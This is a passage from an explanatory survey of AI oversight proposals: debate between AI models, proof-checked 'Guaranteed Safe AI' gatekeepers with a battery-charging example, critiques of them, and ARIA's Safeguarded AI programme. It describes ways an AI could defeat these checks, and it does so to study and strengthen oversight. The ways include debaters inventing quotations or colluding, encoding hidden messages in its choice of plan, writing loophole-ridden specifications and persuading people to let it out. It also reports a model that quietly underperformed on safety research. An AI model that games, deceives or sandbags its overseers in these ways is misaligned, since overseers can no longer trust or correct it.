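Kenton and colleagues saw this in early runs without a word limit, when Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate because the judge preferred long texts. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to 50 words, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Giving Alice a rebuttal made that judge more reliable. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

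Several judges may do better than one if their errors differ. Carro and colleagues found that a vote weighted by confidence raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining language-model judges produced a significant gain. When copies of the same model discussed a case, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

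### Debaters that cooperate

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. In doubly-efficient debate, if Bob never objects, the judge accepts Alice's final answer without checking any step. If neither debater is truthful, they can therefore get a wrong answer accepted by having Bob stay silent. An interactive proof with one prover avoids this weakness because the verifier chooses its own questions.

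During training, the rewards discourage such cooperation, since Bob loses whenever Alice wins. The rewards may not prevent it if the two are copies of one model and that model has a goal other than the reward. After training, there may be no reward. The 2023 paper proposes trusting Alice's answers in normal use, without human judgements, as long as Bob raises no objection.

Kenton and colleagues ran the nearest test, in which they prompted both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. If Alice was wrong, Bob was to argue that she was right. Training largely overrode Alice's instructions, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without them. Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because the aim to mislead came from a prompt rather than from training.

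## Proposals to oversee capable AI through checked proofs

Debate leaves the final decision to a judge who may be wrong. Several other proposals keep the sound checker used in program verification and try to use it to check actions in the world. Someone then has to supply exact rules and a definition of bad outcomes, because a plan, unlike a program, doesn't come with them.

### World model, specification and verifier

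*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether an output meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system proposes a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification. Its outputs reach the world only through the verifier, so nobody has to know how the system works. People don't have to understand the proof either, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

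Suppose an AI system controls the charging of a large battery on a power grid. If the battery's temperature is T, the world model puts its temperature one minute later at

0.9 · T + 0.1 · A + h,

where A is the outside temperature and h is the heat from charging, all in degrees Celsius. The model does not forecast the weather and assumes only that A is at most 35. The specification is that T never exceeds 50. T is now 30.

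The AI proposes to charge for an hour at a rate that makes h equal to 1. With the plan it sends a certificate, "T is at most 45". The verifier runs the same three checks as for a loop invariant:

1. T is 30 at the start, which is at most 45.
2. If T is at most 45, then a minute later it is at most 0.9 · 45 + 3.5 + 1 = 45.
3. 45 is below the limit of 50.

The verifier accepts the proof, and a trusted program called a gatekeeper sends the plan to the battery. If the AI had proposed h = 2 for an hour, no valid proof would exist, because at an outside temperature of 35 degrees the battery would exceed 50 degrees in the sixteenth minute. The verifier would accept a ten-minute plan with h = 2, since the battery would reach only 46.3 degrees.

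The guarantee lasts only as long as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs and keeping a simple backup controller ready. If the outside temperature rises to 40, the monitor detects that an assumption has failed, and the backup stops the charging. They also show how to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

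(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, so even a small chance of error per step weakens long-term guarantees.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on scales, from which these are examples:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law |
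| Specification | Judges' general impressions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof that limits the probability of failure |

### Proofs built into hardware

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends Necula's proof-carrying code to physical devices. It proposes chips that run only code with a proof that it meets the chip's specification, and drones, laboratory machines and factories that check a proof before they act. In its example, a terrorist group tries to use AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not produce a dangerous virus, the data centre would not run uncertified software, the DNA synthesis machine would reject the order, and the drones would not fly. Because each device would check independently,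 the attackers would have to get past all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues would let a neural network keep running behind the gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful deployed systems will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. In their proposal, neural networks would discover algorithms, and AI tools would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. They call this the only path to guaranteed control of highly capable AI, arguing that no system, however intelligent, can do "what's provably impossible".

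A checked proof guarantees only what its theorem covers. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware, which the proofs did not describe. Proofs about the hardware would prevent some of these attacks, but they would depend on a model of the hardware.

### Narrow and general uses

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives examples that range from routine engineering to managing the planet's climate. They differ greatly in how much somebody has to model and define:

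| Use | The world model must describe | The specification must define |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program from C to Rust | Permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities | Equivalent behaviour without certain security flaws |
| Managing a data centre | Shared computers and the barriers between users | Fair allocation, legal limits and security |
| Driving a car | Other road users, weather and sensors | A ranked set of driving rules |
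| Diagnosing illness | The human body and its environment | A correct diagnosis and effective treatment |
| Stabilising the climate | The climate's response to interventions | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems |

For software, the model can be close to exact because people designed the system being modelled. Medicine and climate science have no comparable model.

Much recent work is limited to software. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* uses the term "scalable formal oversight", which Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined for any attempt to contain AI by formal methods. The containment should work whatever the AI inside it is like. If models become very useful but nobody can be sure of their aims, people can still demand proofs about the code the models write. The paper calls for research on proof checkers that withstand attack, which the false Collatz disproof showed to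 be necessary, and on sandboxes in which AI agents can safely run programs. It also calls for a theory of what an agent can do by combining harmless-looking tools. For example, a program that downloads files and another that displays them may each be safe, but an agent with both can receive messages from outside.

The essay acknowledges that such a box has limits. Code may satisfy every stated rule and still be dangerous in a way nobody specified, and an AI system that cannot escape through software may persuade a person to help it.

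### The missing model of the world

The main objection to general uses of checked proofs is that nobody can write a faithful model of the relevant part of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

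Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a state-of-the-art project simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

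Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, one that allows for everything that could happen, along with some things that could not. The battery model is sound if the outside temperature never exceeds 35, even though the model cannot predict the temperature on any given day. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour the same way, by requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in a broad range.

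For viruses, Ammann proposes comparing every protein that a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone, so the test can ignore the rest of the body. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current abilities. The test would also miss routes to harm that don't require infection. Dickson mentions that someone could use a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

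A model that allows for too many possibilities is useless. If the battery model let the outside temperature reach 60, the verifier would reject every plan for the next hour, including a plan to leave the battery alone. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the 2024 paper and declined co-authorship, doubts that anyone can build models that are both sound and informative for complex settings. A commenter on a forum post about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that attempts to build a model that is as predictive as the AI itself and that people can understand would fail "even with vast amounts of AI labor".

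Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems capable of threatening humanity are possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too, because such systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. But people may be unable to read or audit the AI's model. A safety proof also needs a model that covers more than the AI's, because it must account for every harmful side effect, not just the events on which the AI's plan depends.

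In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else. Proving that the machine makes only listed sequences is far easier than proving that a sequence is safe, but the board must still make the scientific judgement and approve every new sequence. Dickson was still criticizing a real proposal, because one example in the 2024 paper is an AI system that verifies whether a sequence's risk stays below a set limit.

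Dickson also notes that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes, because it could have a manufacturing fault or a hidden back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These can help link a proof to a device, but somebody still has to inspect how the device was made.

### Defining harm

Even with a perfect model, someone has to define what the AI must not do. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" is hard to formalise. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. An easier measure, such as the number of reported injuries, may track harm well until a capable system optimises against it, for instance by making people less likely to report injuries. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where a rule against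 false statements would not catch a genuine photograph that can mislead people when posted out of context.

Ammann's answer is to specify less. People can list the states that a system must avoid in a particular setting, such as a battery above 50 degrees, without defining human welfare. They can also verify that the system stays recoverable. A capable AI controls the system, and the verifier checks only that a simple backup could still take over safely after the next few steps, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI's long-term plans. The battery's backup stops the charging, after which T falls whenever it is above the outside temperature. The AI may therefore charge at h = 2 as long as the temperature a minute later would be at most 50 degrees, and the backup takes over if charging would exceed that limit.

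This approach works where people can name the dangerous states and a safe fallback exists. Ammann does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Power grids and supply chains suit it better. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates use well-understood settings like these to argue that Guaranteed Safe AI is feasible, but cite the dangers of general-purpose AI to argue that it is important.

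### AI systems that write the model or the specification

Writing models and specifications by hand takes so much work that advocates expect AI to help. But an AI system that writes them can make its own proposals pass the check. If it set the maximum outside temperature at 35 degrees for a site that reaches 42, every proof about the battery would remain valid, but the battery could still overheat. A monitor would catch this error because it measures the outside temperature, but it would miss the omission of something nobody measures, such as heat from a neighbouring machine.

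Advocates agree that this part must stay with people. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications, with AI helping to make them complete. Ammann wants narrow AI systems to suggest parts of a model and human experts to audit the whole. The narrow systems could also look for surprising consequences, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. A person can check such a case without trusting the AI that found it. But a system could protect a loophole by leaving out the cases that expose it.

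Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, summarises the division of labour as "let the human check the question". The earlier cases of correct proofs of unintended statements suggest that this is hard even in mathematics. A comment on *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, with which the essay's author agrees, adds that better tools for writing specifications only move the problem, because no proof can establish that a specification matches the world.

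The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, includes this in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed until Ammann took over. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore designing ways for a small group of people to audit these while many AI agents do the rest of the work. It also funds work on how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks, since a specification contains choices about acceptable risk even if an engineer wrote it.

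### Proofs at the needed scale

Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of a large neural network "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees, but replies that Guaranteed Safe AI only needs proofs about the plan, code or small controller that the network produced, not about its weights. A plan for the next hour is also easier to verify than a policy meant to run indefinitely. If the AI does not submit a new plan and proof by the end of the hour, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

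Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but not with the harder problems of modelling and specification. The first half of that prediction was correct. By late 2026, AI systems had written proofs millions of lines long about mathematics and compiled software, so the effort that proofs require is now a much weaker objection to verifying programs.

Physical systems are harder to verify. Researchers could not verify the neural controller of a drone with only twelve state variables, and a national power grid has vastly more. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to split large systems into components and prove each one separately. That requires a specification for each component, and some have none. For instance, nobody has exactly defined correct object recognition for a self-driving car, although it is easy to state the rule that the car as a whole must not hit anything. Existing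 tools can infer what each component must guarantee, but they have to work on much larger systems than they have so far.

### Choosing among valid proposals

Even if the model were faithful, the specification complete for what it covers, and the checker free of bugs, the proposer would still decide which valid proposals to submit.

In the battery example, the AI could set h to either 0.9 or 1 in each minute. Every combination keeps T at or below 45, so there are 2⁶⁰ provably safe plans for an hour, and the verifier would correctly accept any of them. The AI could use its choice of plan to send a 60-bit message to anyone who can read the charging records, including another AI system. Or it could choose the safe plan that suits it best in some respect the specification omits, such as the price of electricity.

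Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give the one correct answer or decline, so its response to each request conveys at most one bit. For the battery, people could ask for the plan that stores the most energy within the temperature limit, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. A weaker version limits how many solutions the AI may choose from. If eight are allowed, its choice among them conveys at most three bits.

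Uniqueness requires people to specify exactly what they want, as well as what they want to avoid. That is reasonable for a charging schedule, but a request for a computer program or a drug design has many good answers. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI did only tasks with provably unique solutions. Another pointed out that an AI could also send information through its response time or energy use. Information also accumulates across requests, so 1,000 requests could reveal 1,000 bits. To limit this, people would have to use the system less often, which would reduce its value.

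### Withheld effort

A proposer can also submit nothing, or a worse proposal than it could have found. Soundness only prevents the checker from accepting wrong proposals. If the AI reports that it found no safe way to charge faster than h = 0.5, the verifier has nothing to check. Here people know from the calculation above that h = 1 is safe, but they would need the AI for harder problems. They could require a proof that no better plan exists, and for a small battery the AI could provide one. For most hard problems, even an honest system might find neither a better plan nor a proof that there is none, so people could not distinguish its failure from a refusal to try.

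In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when they were framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when framed as capabilities research. A proof checker would have caught errors in the work the model submitted, but not the missing items.

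An AI system can steer a research programme by failing selectively. If it completed every request except those that would improve oversight of AI, it would never submit a false proof, yet it would influence which technologies people have. The ARIA plan assumes that AI can speed up formal methods without being blindly trusted, though Ammann acknowledges that how much people gain still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. Using several unrelated models would help if at least one of them tried to complete the request. Tasks with known solutions can also reveal a lack of effort, if the model cannot tell them from other tasks.

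### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

When it began in 2024, ARIA's programme was as ambitious as the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. Its goal was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped plans to fund a team to train specialised models for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the training to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

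The programme later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to developers making high-risk AI openly available. The programme had assumed they might not, and had hoped to offer gatekeepers as an alternative to general chat interfaces. The 2026 plan adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

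By December 2026, the £59 million programme was putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also opened a continuing call for teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The programme ends in late 2027.

The shift matches the state of the evidence:

| Part of the proposals | State in late 2026 |
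|---|---|
| Checking AI-written proofs | In use on proofs of millions of lines |
| Verified software | Demonstrated for stated properties |
| Verified controllers | Demonstrated for small systems, relative to their equations |
| Monitors with backup controllers | Established engineering practice |
| Proofs about sandboxes for AI agents | Funded research |
| Chips and laboratory machines that demand proofs | Proposal |
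| Audited models of biology or society | Proposal |
| A gatekeeper for general-purpose AI | Proposal |

The best test of verified software under attack came before the current AI systems, in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Professional attackers tried to break into vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, that ran formally verified components, and the components withstood the attacks. People wrote those proofs with great effort, and the ARIA projects are meant to test whether AI can write such proofs for ordinary production software.

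The programme's work on physical systems has mostly reached the modelling stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and is now developing tools with industrial partners. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter called this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that would test it. The cancelled second phase would have included such tests in physical settings. The 2026 plan still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, including systems in which a single proof covers a controller, a monitor and a backup together.
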